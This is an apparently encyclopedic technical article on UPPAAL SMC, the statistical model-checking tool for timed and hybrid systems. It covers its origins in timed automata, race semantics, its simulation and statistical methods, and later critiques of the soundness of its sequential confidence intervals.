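# UPPAAL SMC: Kim Guldstrand Larsen and statistical model checking of timed and hybrid systems

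## Before 2011: checking real-time systems for their worst cases

UPPAAL SMC is a software tool that estimates the probability of a given behaviour in a system where timing matters, such as a network protocol, a railway crossing or a heating controller. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model. The tool then simulates the model many times with random delays and estimates the probability from the outcomes, with a stated margin of error. This method is called statistical model checking (SMC). The tool grew out of UPPAAL, which examines every possible behaviour of a model and does not use probabilities.

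Kim Guldstrand Larsen, a computer scientist at Aalborg University in Denmark, contributed to both. Larsen created UPPAAL with Paul Pettersson and Wang Yi of Uppsala University in Sweden (the name combines the first three letters of Uppsala and Aalborg), and Uppaal's *Team* page still lists Larsen among the developers. The first version came out in 1995. In *UPPAAL in 1995*, Bengtsson, Larsen and colleagues (1996) described it as a suite for verifying safety (nothing bad ever happens) and bounded liveness (something good happens before a deadline).

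### Timed automata

UPPAAL's models are timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced around 1990. A timed automaton is a finite state machine with real-valued clocks that it can test and reset. In *A Tutorial on Uppaal*, Behrmann, David and Larsen (2005) explain the parts with a very small example. It has one clock, x, and one location, which is a named condition the machine can be in. An edge leads from the location back to itself. The edge has a guard, x ≥ 2, which means the machine may take it only when x is at least 2. Taking the edge resets x to 0.

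A guard permits a move without forcing it, so this machine could wait for 3 time units or for 30,000. To make it move, the modeller adds an invariant, x ≤ 3, to the location, and the machine may stay there only while the invariant holds. Every reset then comes between 2 and 3 time units after the last. Putting both bounds in the guard would not guarantee this, because the machine could wait until x passed 3 and then be stuck there forever.

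The model allows a delay of 2.1 or 2.9, but it contains no probabilities, so neither is more likely than the other.

Real systems have several parts, so a model is usually a network of automata that run in parallel and synchronise by signals. In the same tutorial, one automaton models a lamp and another models its user. When the user presses the switch, the lamp turns on low and a clock resets. A second press within 5 time units makes the lamp bright, and a later one turns it off. In a larger example, a favourite of the UPPAAL group, several trains approach a one-track bridge. Each train is an automaton, and a controller has to stop each one while it can still brake.

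Clocks in a plain timed automaton all run at the same speed. To measure energy or money, the modeller needs a quantity that grows faster in some locations than in others, and a priced timed automaton provides one. *Quantitative Analysis of Real-Time Systems Using Priced Timed Automata* (Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, 2011) works through an example where cost grows by 5 per time unit in the first location. The automaton can then go to a location with rate 10 and finish for an added cost of 1, or to a location with rate 1 and finish for an added cost of 7. Either way it finishes at time 2. If it spends t time units in the first location, the first route costs 5t + 10(2 − t) + 1, which is 21 − 5t, and the second costs 5t + (2 − t) + 7, which is 9 + 4t. The lowest possible cost is 9, reached by leaving at once by the second route.

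In this version of the model, cost is only observed. No guard may test it, so it never affects what the automaton can do next. This restriction keeps exhaustive analysis possible.

### What exhaustive checking can settle

Model checking exhaustively analyses a model to decide whether every possible behaviour satisfies a property. For the trains, the obvious property is that no two are ever on the bridge together. UPPAAL either confirms this for all reachable states or finds a sequence of steps that puts two trains on the bridge at once.

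A clock holds a real number, so even the one-location machine has infinitely many states, and no program can visit them one by one. Alur and Dill solved this by grouping the states into finitely many regions. Guards and invariants compare clocks only with whole numbers, so a machine whose single clock reads 0.31 can go on to visit the same locations, in the same order, as one whose clock reads 0.32. States belong to the same region if they agree on the whole-number part of each clock, which clocks are exactly at a whole number, and which clock will reach its next whole number first. Once a clock passes the largest constant in the model, these details no longer matter for that clock. Bouyer and colleagues' illustration, with two clocks and a largest constant of 2, has 44 regions. In practice the regions are too numerous to list, so UPPAAL works with bigger blocks called zones, which are sets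 of clock values described by a handful of inequalities.

UPPAAL can use the same method to find the largest and smallest values that a clock can take, so an engineer can ask for the worst response time of a task. UPPAAL's *SMC Case Studies* page gives a best-case time for FireWire, a standard for connecting multimedia devices. When two nodes compete to become the leader, the first node needs at least 164 milliseconds to win.

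The method also finds faults that testing misses. Larsen's slides *Validation and Performance Analysis of CPS in UPPAAL* (2017) describe an infrared link from Bang & Olufsen, the Danish audio company. People had known for ten years that it had a bug. The team had 2,800 lines of assembler code, three flowcharts and one company engineer to work from, and building the model took three months. UPPAAL then found an error that took at least 1,998 steps to reach. The company's laboratory confirmed the error, and the team corrected the design and verified the correction in UPPAAL.

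### Too many states, and no sense of what is likely

*Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2011), the report that laid the basis for UPPAAL SMC, opens with two complaints about the exhaustive approach. One is state explosion, which means that the work grows exponentially with the number of components. If one train can be in five states, two trains can be in twenty-five combinations of states, even without counting their clocks.

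Behrmann, David and colleagues published timings in *Developing Uppaal over 15 years* that show how steeply checking time grows with the number of processes. One benchmark was Fischer's protocol, which uses timing to stop processes from using a shared resource at the same time. UPPAAL 4.1.2 checked seven processes in 0.3 seconds but took 341 seconds, over a thousand times as long, to check twelve. The older version 3.4.6 had needed 4,706 seconds for seven, so a speed-up of more than ten-thousandfold raised the practical limit from about seven processes to about twelve.

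Bulychev, David and colleagues (2012), in *UPPAAL-SMC*, describe an earlier study of LMAC, a protocol that the nodes of a wireless sensor network use to share out transmission slots. State explosion limited the study to networks of up to five nodes. It found networks in which messages could go on colliding forever, but an exhaustive check gives the same verdict whether this happens in one start-up in three or one in a million. According to Uppaal's page on the case, a designer who doesn't know the probability cannot judge how critical the problem is.

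The second complaint is that exhaustive checking of a real-time model yields hard bounds, but two designs with identical bounds can perform very differently. David and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players, Axel and Alex, each have three nails to hammer in and share one hammer. Each nail takes a time somewhere within a fixed interval and uses energy at a fixed rate. The interval and the rate depend on the player and the nail. Axel starts fast, using a lot of energy, and is slow by the last nail. Alex does roughly the opposite. Whenever both want the hammer, they compete for it, and the slower one waits until the other's nail is in.

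UPPAAL's kind of analysis gives both players a best time of 59 seconds and a worst time of 150, so it doesn't show who is more likely to win. David and colleagues then let each player draw delays at random. If every value in the interval is equally likely, Axel wins 59% of the time and Alex 41%. The odds also depend on energy. Axel is more likely to win when it is unlimited, but Alex is more likely to win when it is capped at 52 units.

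The example is persuasive, but it also shows that calculating a probability requires assumptions about how likely the different delays are. The bounds of 59 and 150 seconds hold wherever the delays fall within their intervals, but the 59% would change if Alex tended to finish near the fast end of each interval. The calculated probability is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

### Why the exhaustive method could not simply be extended

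Exhaustive checking with priced timed automata cannot handle richer models such as a sensor that shuts down when its battery is empty. The battery level falls faster while the radio is on, so it behaves like a clock with a changing rate. The shutdown needs a guard that tests this level, and the restriction on priced timed automata forbids such guards.

The restriction keeps reachability decidable. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to timed automata makes reachability undecidable. This means that no algorithm, however fast the computer, can take any such model and always correctly answer whether it can reach a given state.

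The proof, which Mitra summarises for students in *Reachability analysis*, uses two-counter machines. These are simple imaginary computers with two whole-number counters and a short program, and they can carry out any computation. Alan Turing's result rules out a general method for telling whether such a machine ever halts. If an automaton can imitate the machine, with "halted" as one of its locations, a general method for reachability would also decide halting, so no such method can exist. To imitate the machine, the automaton must store each counter in a clock. A common way is to store the number n as the clock value 1/2ⁿ, so that adding one to the counter means halving the clock. Clocks that run at different speeds make this halving possible. Ordinary timed automata can't do it because their clocks all run at the same speed, which is why a general method for reachability still exists for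 them.

David and colleagues wanted clocks that could run at different rates in different locations and be tested without restriction. Their models have the same expressive power as linear hybrid automata, which combine discrete jumps with quantities that change at constant rates. Reachability is undecidable for that class, so no tool can always finish with a proof for every model. Particular models may still be solvable, and researchers had some procedures that sometimes terminate and others that approximate. In *Uppaal SMC Tutorial*, David, Larsen and colleagues (2015) write that the best UPPAAL could originally do for such systems was to approximate them with timed automata.

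Simulation avoids the difficulty because a program can follow one run up to a time limit, whatever the clock rates are, and check whether the run has reached the bad state by then. This requires that the model cannot take infinitely many steps in a finite time, an assumption that Bulychev and colleagues state explicitly.

### Statistical model checking before UPPAAL SMC

Engineers had been running random simulations, called Monte Carlo methods, for decades. Statistical model checking later combined simulation with a formal model, a precisely stated property and a statistical test that bounds the chance of a wrong answer.

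In 1989 Larsen and Arne Skou, a colleague at Aalborg who later worked on the Bang & Olufsen case, published work on testing probabilistic processes. They showed that if two processes differ in a certain precise sense, repeated testing can tell them apart with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The work was theoretical and came with no tool for engineers. Part of it concerned a probabilistic version of Hennessy–Milner logic, a language for describing what a process can do next. According to David and colleagues, the first attempts to apply hypothesis testing used a logic of this kind.

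Statistical model checking took its modern form in the 2000s. *Time for Statistical Model Checking of Real-Time Systems*, the first paper on UPPAAL SMC by David, Larsen and colleagues, cites as sources for the method a 2004 paper by Koushik Sen, Mahesh Viswanathan and Gul Agha and Håkan Younes's 2005 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Sen and colleagues studied black-box systems, which the analyst can watch but not control, and judged them from runs already recorded. Younes could generate new runs as needed, so he sampled until the evidence was strong enough. According to David and colleagues, he was the first to apply hypothesis testing to stochastic systems with properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the node replies within 100 milliseconds".

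The alternative to statistical methods at the time was numerical methods, which compute a probability directly from the model. In *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, Younes and Simmons (2006) argue that numerical methods scale poorly as the model grows. State explosion was therefore a problem for computing probabilities as well as for checking worst cases. A simulation, by contrast, needs only the current state and a way to pick the next one. Younes and Simmons also acknowledge that a statistical test cannot guarantee a correct result.

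An exhaustive check proves something about every behaviour of the model. A statistical check instead estimates a probability from simulated runs, with a known chance that the estimate is wrong. Bulychev and colleagues note that simulation never gives 100% confidence, but the user can limit the risk of error, and the method takes far less time and memory and is sometimes the only option. A single run that reaches the bad state proves that the model can reach it, but no number of runs that miss it can prove that the next one will miss it too. If the Bang & Olufsen error needed 1,998 particular steps in a row, random simulation could easily have missed it as well.

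In 2011 this still left out the systems that UPPAAL's users cared about. Younes's tool worked on a class of random processes whose descriptions include probabilities, but a network of timed automata gives only intervals of possible delays. Simulating the trains or the hammerers first required deciding how likely each delay is and which component moves first when several are waiting to act.

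## 2011: probabilities from races between components

In 2011 David, Larsen and colleagues, in *Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata*, modelled a network's behaviour as a repeated race between its components. Each component independently draws a random delay. The one with the shortest delay acts first and broadcasts a signal, the others react to it, and the race starts again. This rule, known as race semantics, gives a definite probability to each thing a network of priced timed automata can do.

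### How a component draws its delay

If the invariant of the component's current location limits the wait, the delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between the earliest moment the component can send a signal and the latest moment the invariant allows. For the one-location machine with guard x ≥ 2 and invariant x ≤ 3, the delay would be uniform between 2 and 3.

If nothing limits how long a component can wait, its delay is exponential rather than uniform, because no uniform distribution exists over an infinite range. The modeller supplies the rate r. The mean wait is 1/r, and the probability of still waiting after t time units is e^(−rt). If the component could send several signals when its delay ends, it picks one at random, with equal probability unless the modeller has set weights.

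The construction needs three assumptions. Components must accept every signal at any time, so that a receiver cannot block a sender. If the modeller has drawn no edge for a signal, the component ignores it. Components must also be deterministic, so a given signal in a given state leads to only one next state. Finally, time must diverge, which means that no run can take infinitely many steps in a finite time.

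Ordinary UPPAAL models can use handshakes as well as broadcasts. In a handshake, the sender has to wait for a partner, so its delay would also depend on that partner. In the 2015 tutorial, David and colleagues explain that they allow only broadcasts so that no component in the race can be blocked.

### From delays to the probability of a run

Suppose the network is in state s. The probability that the next signals are a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, in that order, is (in slightly simplified notation):

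P(s, a₁a₂…aₙ) = ∫ f(t) · W(t) · g(a₁) · P(s′, a₂…aₙ) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

Only one component can send a₁, and f(t) is the probability density with which it draws the delay t. W(t) is the probability that every other component draws a longer delay. Since the draws are independent, W(t) is the product of the separate probabilities. g(a₁) is the probability that this component sends a₁ rather than another signal available to it at that moment. The last factor is the same calculation for the remaining signals, starting from s′, the state of the network after t time units and the signal a₁. An empty sequence has probability 1, which ends the recursion.

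David and colleagues illustrate this with three small automata. A sends a within 1 time unit, and B sends b within 2. T reaches its target location if it receives a and then b. If b comes first, T ignores it and never reaches the target, because B sends only once.

Here f(t) is 1 for t between 0 and 1, and W(t) is 1 − t/2. The other two factors are 1, because A has only one signal to send and b is then certain to follow by time 2. The integral is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A's delay averages 0.5, so B acts first with probability 0.5/2 = 0.25.

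### Same behaviours, different probabilities

The paper then merges A and B into a single automaton that can send the same signals at the same times. An exhaustive check would give the same results for both versions. But the merged automaton draws only one delay, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then picks a or b with equal chances, so the probability of reaching the target falls to 0.50.

Merging loses the independence of A and B. In the race, the time of the first signal is not uniform, because either component can end the wait. Its density is 1.5 − t, so early signals are more likely than late ones. The chance that the first signal is a depends on when it arrives, rising from 2/3 at time 0 to 1 at time 1. A modeller could recover 0.75 by writing this density and these changing probabilities into the merged automaton, but would have to work them out first, whereas the race produces them from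 two simple components. David and colleagues claim more generally that such races can generate arbitrarily complex random behaviour.

Earlier work had attached probabilities to one automaton at a time. *Stochastic Timed Automata* (2014) sets out that approach in full, with a distribution over delays in every state and a weight on every edge. The approach suits a system that is a single process. The example shows that, for a network, how a modeller divides the system into components can change the answer even when the possible behaviours stay the same.

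The choice of distribution matters just as much. In a third version, B has no time limit and draws an exponential delay at rate 1/2. For T to reach the target within 2 time units, B must signal after A but before time 2. The probability is 2(1 − e^(−1/2)) − e^(−1), about 0.42 (the paper prints 0.41). Some of the drop from 0.75 comes from B's longer mean delay, which is 2 instead of 1. But at rate 1, which restores the old mean, the probability would still be only 1 − e^(−1) − e^(−2), about 0.50, so changing the shape of the distribution alone lowers the original probability by a third.

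### Generating one run

The integral gains another level with every signal, so computing it for a realistic network soon becomes impractical. The 2011 algorithm generates random runs instead, each up to a bound on time or cost:

1. Every component draws a delay.
2. The program finds the shortest delay, d.
3. If the run would hit its bound before d has passed, the program advances the clocks to the bound and stops.
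4. Otherwise each clock advances by d times its current rate, the winner takes one of its available edges, the other components react, and the program returns to step 1.

In the example, T also has a cost clock, which grows by 4 per time unit until a arrives and by 2 per time unit after that. If A draws a delay of 0.6 and B draws 1.5, A signals first, when the cost is 2.4. B signals 0.9 time units later, and T reaches its target at a cost of 4.2. If A draws 0.8 and B draws 0.3, B signals first and the run fails. About 7,500 out of 10,000 runs would succeed.

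In the preprint, David and colleagues state as a theorem that a run generated in this way satisfies a property with exactly the probability that the integral defines. The fraction of generated runs that satisfy the property therefore estimates this probability.

Step 1 makes the losers draw new delays, although they have already waited for a while. With the default distributions, this does not change the probabilities. A uniform delay that has outlasted 0.6 time units is still uniform over what remains, and the distribution of the time left in an exponential delay does not depend on the time already spent. David, Larsen and colleagues explain in *Statistical Model Checking in Uppaal* that the tool therefore keeps the losers' delays and subtracts the elapsed time, if the winner's move has not affected anything those delays depend on. They report a major gain in speed.

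They also describe difficulties that are not obvious from the theory. An edge with the guard x == 3 has probability 0 if the component may wait until x reaches 4, because a random delay almost never ends at exactly 3. With the invariant x ≤ 3, the same edge is certain to fire at 3, which is how a modeller writes a time-out. Since computers store clock values only approximately, the tool rounds a clock to the nearest whole number when it comes very close to one. The tool also cannot check in advance that time diverges, so it abandons a run that passes through more than 100,000 states in a row within 0.3 time units.

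Every run ends at a bound, so every question must include one. A user can ask for the probability that a condition becomes true before a chosen clock passes a limit, or that it stays true until then. The clock may measure time, energy or another quantity, and the later tool also accepts a limit on the number of steps. For example, a user must ask whether two messages will collide within 160 time units, rather than whether they will ever collide. The 2015 tutorial warns that such properties describe only a system's early behaviour, which may be a poor guide to its safety in steady operation if the system takes long to settle.

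### Sensor networks and job shops

In the 2011 paper, the team tried the method on LMAC, the sensor-network protocol in which exhaustive checking had found collisions that could go on forever. According to Uppaal's page on the study, the model had four nodes, arranged in a chain or a ring. After a collision, a node chooses how many frames to wait before trying again. The team compared equal weights for the four options (1, 1, 1, 1) with weights they called exponential (4, 2, 1, 1), which made short waits more likely.

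In the chain, 87.06% of runs had no collisions under the exponential weights, compared with 89.21% under the equal weights. David and colleagues give no margin of error with these figures, so the two-point gap is weak evidence of a difference by itself. However, a separate comparison test found more collisions under the exponential weights after the first 14 time units. No run in the chain had more than seven collisions, so the network recovered.

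For the ring, by contrast, the preprint reports that collisions kept piling up in 0.35% of runs. A designer who had known only that endless collisions were possible could now estimate that they occur in roughly one start-up in 290, given the assumed weights.

Simulation also worked on networks too large for the exhaustive method. In a later study of ten-node networks, the team searched 10,000 random layouts in about six and a half hours on a 32-core cluster. In the worst of them, the probability of more than 42 collisions within 2,000 time units was 0.63. A more selective search found layouts where it was 0.92. When the team doubled the run length for the two worst cases, the typical number of collisions also doubled, which suggests that those networks never recover.

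The second experiment measured the speed of UPPAAL and PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker with its own simulation engine. The test cases were job-shop problems, in which several processes each work through a list of tasks and compete for shared resources. Each task takes a random time within an interval, and a scheduler with fixed priorities settles conflicts. Both tools estimated the probability that all processes finish by a given time.

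With 8 processes, 8 tasks each and 3 types of resource, PRISM took 26.5 seconds. UPPAAL took 1.2 seconds on a model built to match PRISM's as closely as possible, 0.9 seconds on a discrete-time model that skips steps in which nothing happens, and 0.7 seconds on a continuous-time model. The closely matched model gives the fairest comparison, and on it UPPAAL was about 22 times faster than PRISM. Increasing the problem from 4 processes with 4 tasks each to 8 processes with 8 tasks each multiplied PRISM's time by ten and UPPAAL's by four.

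The developers of one of the two tools ran this comparison in 2011, so it doesn't show how the tools perform today. The preprint gives the same 26.5 seconds for PRISM but 6.9 and 5.6 seconds for UPPAAL's two faster models. UPPAAL's times fell about eightfold between the two versions of the paper, so the result depended heavily on how well each team had tuned its program.

### When the delays and choices are not random

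The main objection to race semantics is that its default distributions are assumptions about the world, like the equally likely delays in the hammer game. *A Modeling Framework for Schedulability Analysis of Distributed Avionics Systems* (2018) uses these defaults for aircraft software, treating a task's running time as uniform between its best and worst case, and the gaps between irregular tasks as exponential. If real running times cluster near the worst case, the model will underestimate how often tasks miss deadlines. The model also assumes that running times are independent, but tasks that share a memory bus may all slow down together, which separate draws will seldom reproduce.

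A modeller with data can replace the defaults. The theory allows any distribution, and in the tool the rates and weights may depend on the current state. Placing several locations in a row also produces new distributions of the total delay. For example, three waits, each uniform between 2 and 4, add up to a total between 6 and 12 that is most likely to be near 9. Exponential waits can approximate any distribution of delays when combined in sequences and random branches. *Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2012) describes another option, a function that sets a variable to a random value when a component moves.

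These remedies work for a quantity that varies at random, such as a transmission time. They help less when the unknown is a decision, because a scheduler follows a rule and an attacker picks the worst possible moment. If a modeller leaves such a choice open, race semantics resolves it with a random draw, and the resulting probability describes a scheduler or attacker that acts at random. The 2015 tutorial works within this limit and presents the method as a way to evaluate a given controller in a given random environment.

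Other methods leave the choice open and either learn a good strategy for it, as later UPPAAL tools do, or try many strategies. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, point out that many statistical tools implicitly treat choices as uniformly random. Their method represents each strategy by a 32-bit number. When the simulation reaches a state with several options, the program applies a hash function to this number and the state, and uses the result to pick an option. The same number always leads to the same choice in the same state, so the program can follow a strategy without storing a table of its decisions.

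The program then simulates thousands of strategies and keeps the best. On one benchmark with about 2.7 billion states, it finished within 11 seconds, while the exact method ran out of time. A good strategy in the sample shows that its result is achievable, but a better one may exist outside the sample. Similarly, when the strategies belong to an attacker, sampling can find a dangerous one but can't prove that none exists.

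D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026), in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, compute lower and upper bounds on a probability by dividing the range of each random delay into intervals. Their program draws an interval at random but leaves the exact value within it open, along with any other open choices. The resulting model is finite, and the program computes its lowest and highest possible probabilities. In one small example, the true probability ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on how the open choices are made, and the program computed a range of 0.245 to 0.755 in 1.5 seconds.

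That range assumes a scheduler that has access to the time remaining on a random timer. Without that information, a scheduler would succeed with probability 0.5 whichever option it chose. The default of choosing at random also gives 0.5, so for such a scheduler it happens to be exactly right here, and the bounds are far too pessimistic.

On larger models the bounds can become too wide to use. For a file server with a queue, interval abstraction bounded the probability of avoiding an overflow between 0.331 and 0.348, and a simulation of 10 million runs estimated it at 0.340. On a harder variant the bounds widened to 0.171 and 0.644, and the simulation estimate was 0.437. For one queueing model the bounds were 0.000 and 0.979. The method also covers only open choices between actions, so every delay still needs a distribution. In the original file-server model, fetching a file from the archive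 took between 30 and 40 time units, with no distribution specified. To analyse it, D'Argenio and colleagues made the delay uniform, as UPPAAL SMC would have done.

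## 2012 to 2015: the released tool and its statistics

Simulation only approximates the probability that race semantics assigns to a property, so the tool needs rules for how many runs to make and what to conclude from them. According to UPPAAL's *Changelog*, the statistical engine first appeared in a development version in July 2011, and support for differential equations followed in February 2012. In April 2013 the developers replaced the original formula for estimating probabilities with one that usually needs fewer runs. The 2015 tutorial by David and colleagues describes the tool after these changes.

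Many of its examples use the trains and the one-track bridge. Each train now waits an exponentially distributed time before it approaches, and higher-numbered trains wait less on average. Train 5's average wait is a sixth of Train 0's. Crossing takes between 3 and 5 time units, with every value equally likely.

A user can start by plotting a run with the `simulate` query. In one run of 300 time units, the queue at the bridge rarely seemed to fall below three trains after the start. David and colleagues then estimated the probability of this happening at any moment after time 20 to be between 0.102 and 0.123.

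### Estimating a probability

To estimate how likely Train 0 is to reach the bridge within 100 time units, a user types `Pr[<=100](<> Train(0).Cross)`. The square brackets hold the bound, and `<>` means "at some moment"; `[]` in its place would mean "at every moment". A bound on energy or steps could be `energy<=50` or `#<=50`.

The user chooses a margin ε and an error rate α, both 0.05 by default. The tool computes a confidence interval no wider than 2ε from the fraction of runs that satisfy the property. Over many repetitions of this procedure with the default α, at least 95% of the intervals should contain the true probability.

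The original version fixed the number of runs in advance with the Chernoff–Hoeffding formula:

N = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For the default settings, this gives 738 runs. A margin ten times smaller, ±0.005, requires about a hundred times as many runs, 73,778. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% at the default margin increases the count only to 1,060.

The formula gives the same number of runs whatever the true probability is, which is wasteful when nearly every run has the same outcome. The 2013 replacement uses the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the success probability at which the chance of getting at least the observed number of successes is α/2. Its upper end is the success probability at which the chance of getting at most that number is α/2. The tool recalculates the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough.

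For Train 0 this took 383 runs and gave an interval from 0.502 to 0.602. For Train 5 it took only 36 runs and gave an interval from 0.9026 to 1. All 36 runs succeeded, so the lower bound is the probability p at which 36 successes in a row would have a chance of 0.025. Solving p³⁶ = 0.025 gives p = 0.025^(1/36) = 0.9026. After 35 successes the interval would have been 0.10003 wide, just over the limit of 0.1, so the tool needed one more run.

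According to UPPAAL's current documentation, *Confidence Intervals*, the default settings require at most 411 runs, when the probability is near 0.5, and 72 when it is near 0 or 1. The tool now seems to be stricter when every run has the same outcome, since 72 is the smallest number of such runs that gives an interval narrower than 0.05.

In one of the tutorial's examples, a machine draws power at a random level, and the user wants the distribution of its energy use over two time units. The user types `Pr[E<=10](<> t==2)`, where 10 is more energy than any run can use. The answer is certain to be 1, but the tool also records how much energy each run had used when it reached time 2, and plots the results. At the default settings it would stop after a few dozen runs and the plot would be crude, so David and colleagues tightened α to 0.001 and ε to 0.0005, which took 7,598 runs.

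The tool also accepts properties with several time windows, written in the temporal logic weighted MITL. In one example, it estimated a probability between 0.881 and 0.981 that Train 0, at some point between times 10 and 100, starts a stop lasting at least 5 time units. The tool checks such a property by rewriting the formula during a run, keeping only the part that the run has not yet settled.

### Testing a threshold

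Engineers often only need to know whether a probability meets a requirement. They can add a threshold to the query, as in `Pr[<=100](<> Train(0).Cross) >= 0.2`, and the tool applies a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945.

No practical number of runs can reliably separate a probability of 0.2 from one of 0.19999. The user therefore sets an indifference region around the threshold, say 0.19 to 0.21, in which either answer is acceptable. The user also sets two error rates, one for a wrong "yes" when the probability is below the region and one for a wrong "no" when it is above.

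The test keeps a running score. A success is slightly more likely if the probability is 0.21 than if it is 0.19, so each success adds ln(0.21/0.19), about 0.100. Each failure adds ln(0.79/0.81), about −0.025. With both error rates at 5%, the answer is "yes" once the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, and "no" once it falls to −2.94.

If Train 0 crosses in 55% of runs, the score rises by about 0.044 per run on average and reaches the upper limit after roughly 67 runs. David and colleagues ran the query five times, and the tool confirmed it after 66, 62, 65, 67 and 49 runs. Estimating the same probability had taken 383 runs. The test needs so many fewer because 0.55 is far from the threshold of 0.2, and the score moves more slowly when the true probability is closer to the threshold.

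### Comparing two probabilities

A designer choosing between two options may need to know only which probability is larger. The query `Pr[<=100](<> Train(5).Cross) >= Pr[<=100](<> Train(0).Cross)` tests whether Train 5 is at least as likely as Train 0 to cross within 100 time units.

The method extends Wald's test. The tool generates runs in pairs, one for each property, and discards a pair if both runs succeed or both fail, because it favours neither property. In the remaining pairs, it counts how often each property's run succeeded. The user sets two limits on the ratio of the probabilities instead of a region around a threshold. In five attempts, the tool confirmed the train query after 108 to 174 runs, whereas the two separate estimates had used 419 in total.

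The 2011 paper also showed how to reuse runs across time bounds. A run in which a train first reaches the bridge at time 37 succeeds for every bound of 37 or more and fails for every smaller bound. One set of runs can therefore settle the comparison for a series of bounds. The team used this method to find when the two sets of weights in the sensor network began to differ.

### Two rooms and one heater

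The 2012 extension lets a modeller give a clock's rate as an expression that contains other clocks, which amounts to a differential equation. This makes it possible to model a cooling room, which constant rates cannot describe because the rate of cooling depends on the temperature. Models with such rates are stochastic hybrid systems.

The tutorial's example has two rooms that share a heater, which can warm only one at a time. While the heater is on in room 0, the temperature T₀ follows

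T₀′ = K − T₀/10 + A(T₁ − T₀)

K is the heater's power, which the model draws at random between 9 and 12 each time. The second term is heat lost to the outside, and the third is heat flowing in from the other room, where A measures how easily it flows. When the room's heater is off, the equation has no K.

The heater has no thermostat. It waits up to 4 time units, then chooses room 0 with probability 1/4 or room 1 with probability 3/4. It stays on for an exponentially distributed time that averages half a time unit in room 0 and one time unit in room 1.

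David and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.45 to 0.55 that room 0 stays at or below 20 degrees for 100 time units, and 0.65 to 0.75 that room 1 stays at or above 7 degrees. These estimates took 738 runs, the number given by the older formula. Using a comparison query, they confirmed in 258 runs that the heater is better at keeping room 1 warm enough than at keeping room 0 cool enough.

They also tested whether the probability for room 1 is at least 0.69, and the tool accepted this after 902 runs. They contrast this with the 73,778 runs needed for an estimate of comparable precision. The comparison somewhat overstates the test's advantage, because that count also comes from the older formula. Clopper–Pearson needs only about half as many runs at such small margins, though the test would still need far fewer.

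The tool disables exhaustive checking for hybrid models unless the continuous quantities never affect what the automata do. The statistical results, like those for any bounded property, cover only behaviour up to the bound, here the first 100 time units. According to the tutorial, finite runs can also yield estimates for unbounded properties, but only if the analyst knows the size of the model.

The solver is another source of error. In 2015 the tool used Euler's method with a fixed step, which treats every rate as constant until the next step. This can give very inaccurate results on stiff equations, in which some quantities change much faster than others. For example, the true solution of T′ = −10T falls rapidly to zero, but with a step of 0.3, Euler's method multiplies T by 1 − 10 × 0.3 = −2 each time, so a starting value of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8. A small enough step prevents this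 but makes every run slower.

UPPAAL 5.0.0, released in June 2023, instead uses an adaptive Runge–Kutta method, according to the tool's *Options Menu*. The method adjusts the step size to keep the numerical error within limits the user sets. The change matters when interpreting results because a confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the solver computes the temperatures wrongly, more runs produce a narrower interval around the wrong probability.

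### Whether the stated confidence is right

The tool stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough, which has drawn criticism. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, require that a 95% interval contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Several common textbook intervals fail this requirement because they reach the stated level only on average over all possible probabilities. The Clopper–Pearson interval meets it if the user fixes the number of runs in advance, but can fail if the program checks the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough.

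Their survey covers UPPAAL SMC version 5.0.0. They count its estimates as sound when the number of runs is fixed and unsound when the tool determines when to stop. Of the ten surveyed tools that can set the number of runs automatically, only two used a sound method, and both used the inefficient formula that gives 738 runs.

The trouble is that the width of the interval depends on the estimate. A lucky streak makes the interval narrow, so the program is more likely to stop during one. The effect is easy to calculate for the 2015 stopping rule. Suppose a train's true probability of crossing is exactly 0.9:

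- In 2.25% of attempts the first 36 runs all succeed. The tool stops with an interval that starts at 0.9026, so it misses the true value.
- In another 1.35%, there is one failure in the first 36 runs and none in the next 18. The tool stops at run 54 with an interval that starts at 0.9011 and misses again.

The interval is therefore too high in 3.6% of attempts, whereas with a fixed number of runs this could happen in at most 2.5%. The overall error rate also depends on how often the interval is too low. Budde and colleagues calculated the overall rate for 90% intervals with a margin of 0.05 and found that it exceeded 10% for some true probabilities.

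The current documentation still describes the sequential method. According to it, misses should not happen more often than α, but repeated identical outcomes can create false confidence when the probability is near 0 or 1. A user who wants the full guarantee can set the number of runs in the query, as UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* describes. At the default settings, 411 runs would always be enough, but Train 5 would then need 411 runs instead of 36.

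Methods that fix the number of runs in advance now need fewer runs than they used to. In *What Are the Odds?* (2024), Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft proved that the Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when exactly half the runs succeed, so a program can work out beforehand how many runs will be enough. For a 95% interval with a margin of 0.01, Budde and colleagues put this at 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 under the older formula. Meggendorfer and colleagues also report reductions of up to a hundredfold for a different technique, which estimates every transition probability in a model separately.

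Budde and colleagues consider Wald's test sound as long as the user accepts that it may return either answer when the true probability lies inside the indifference region.

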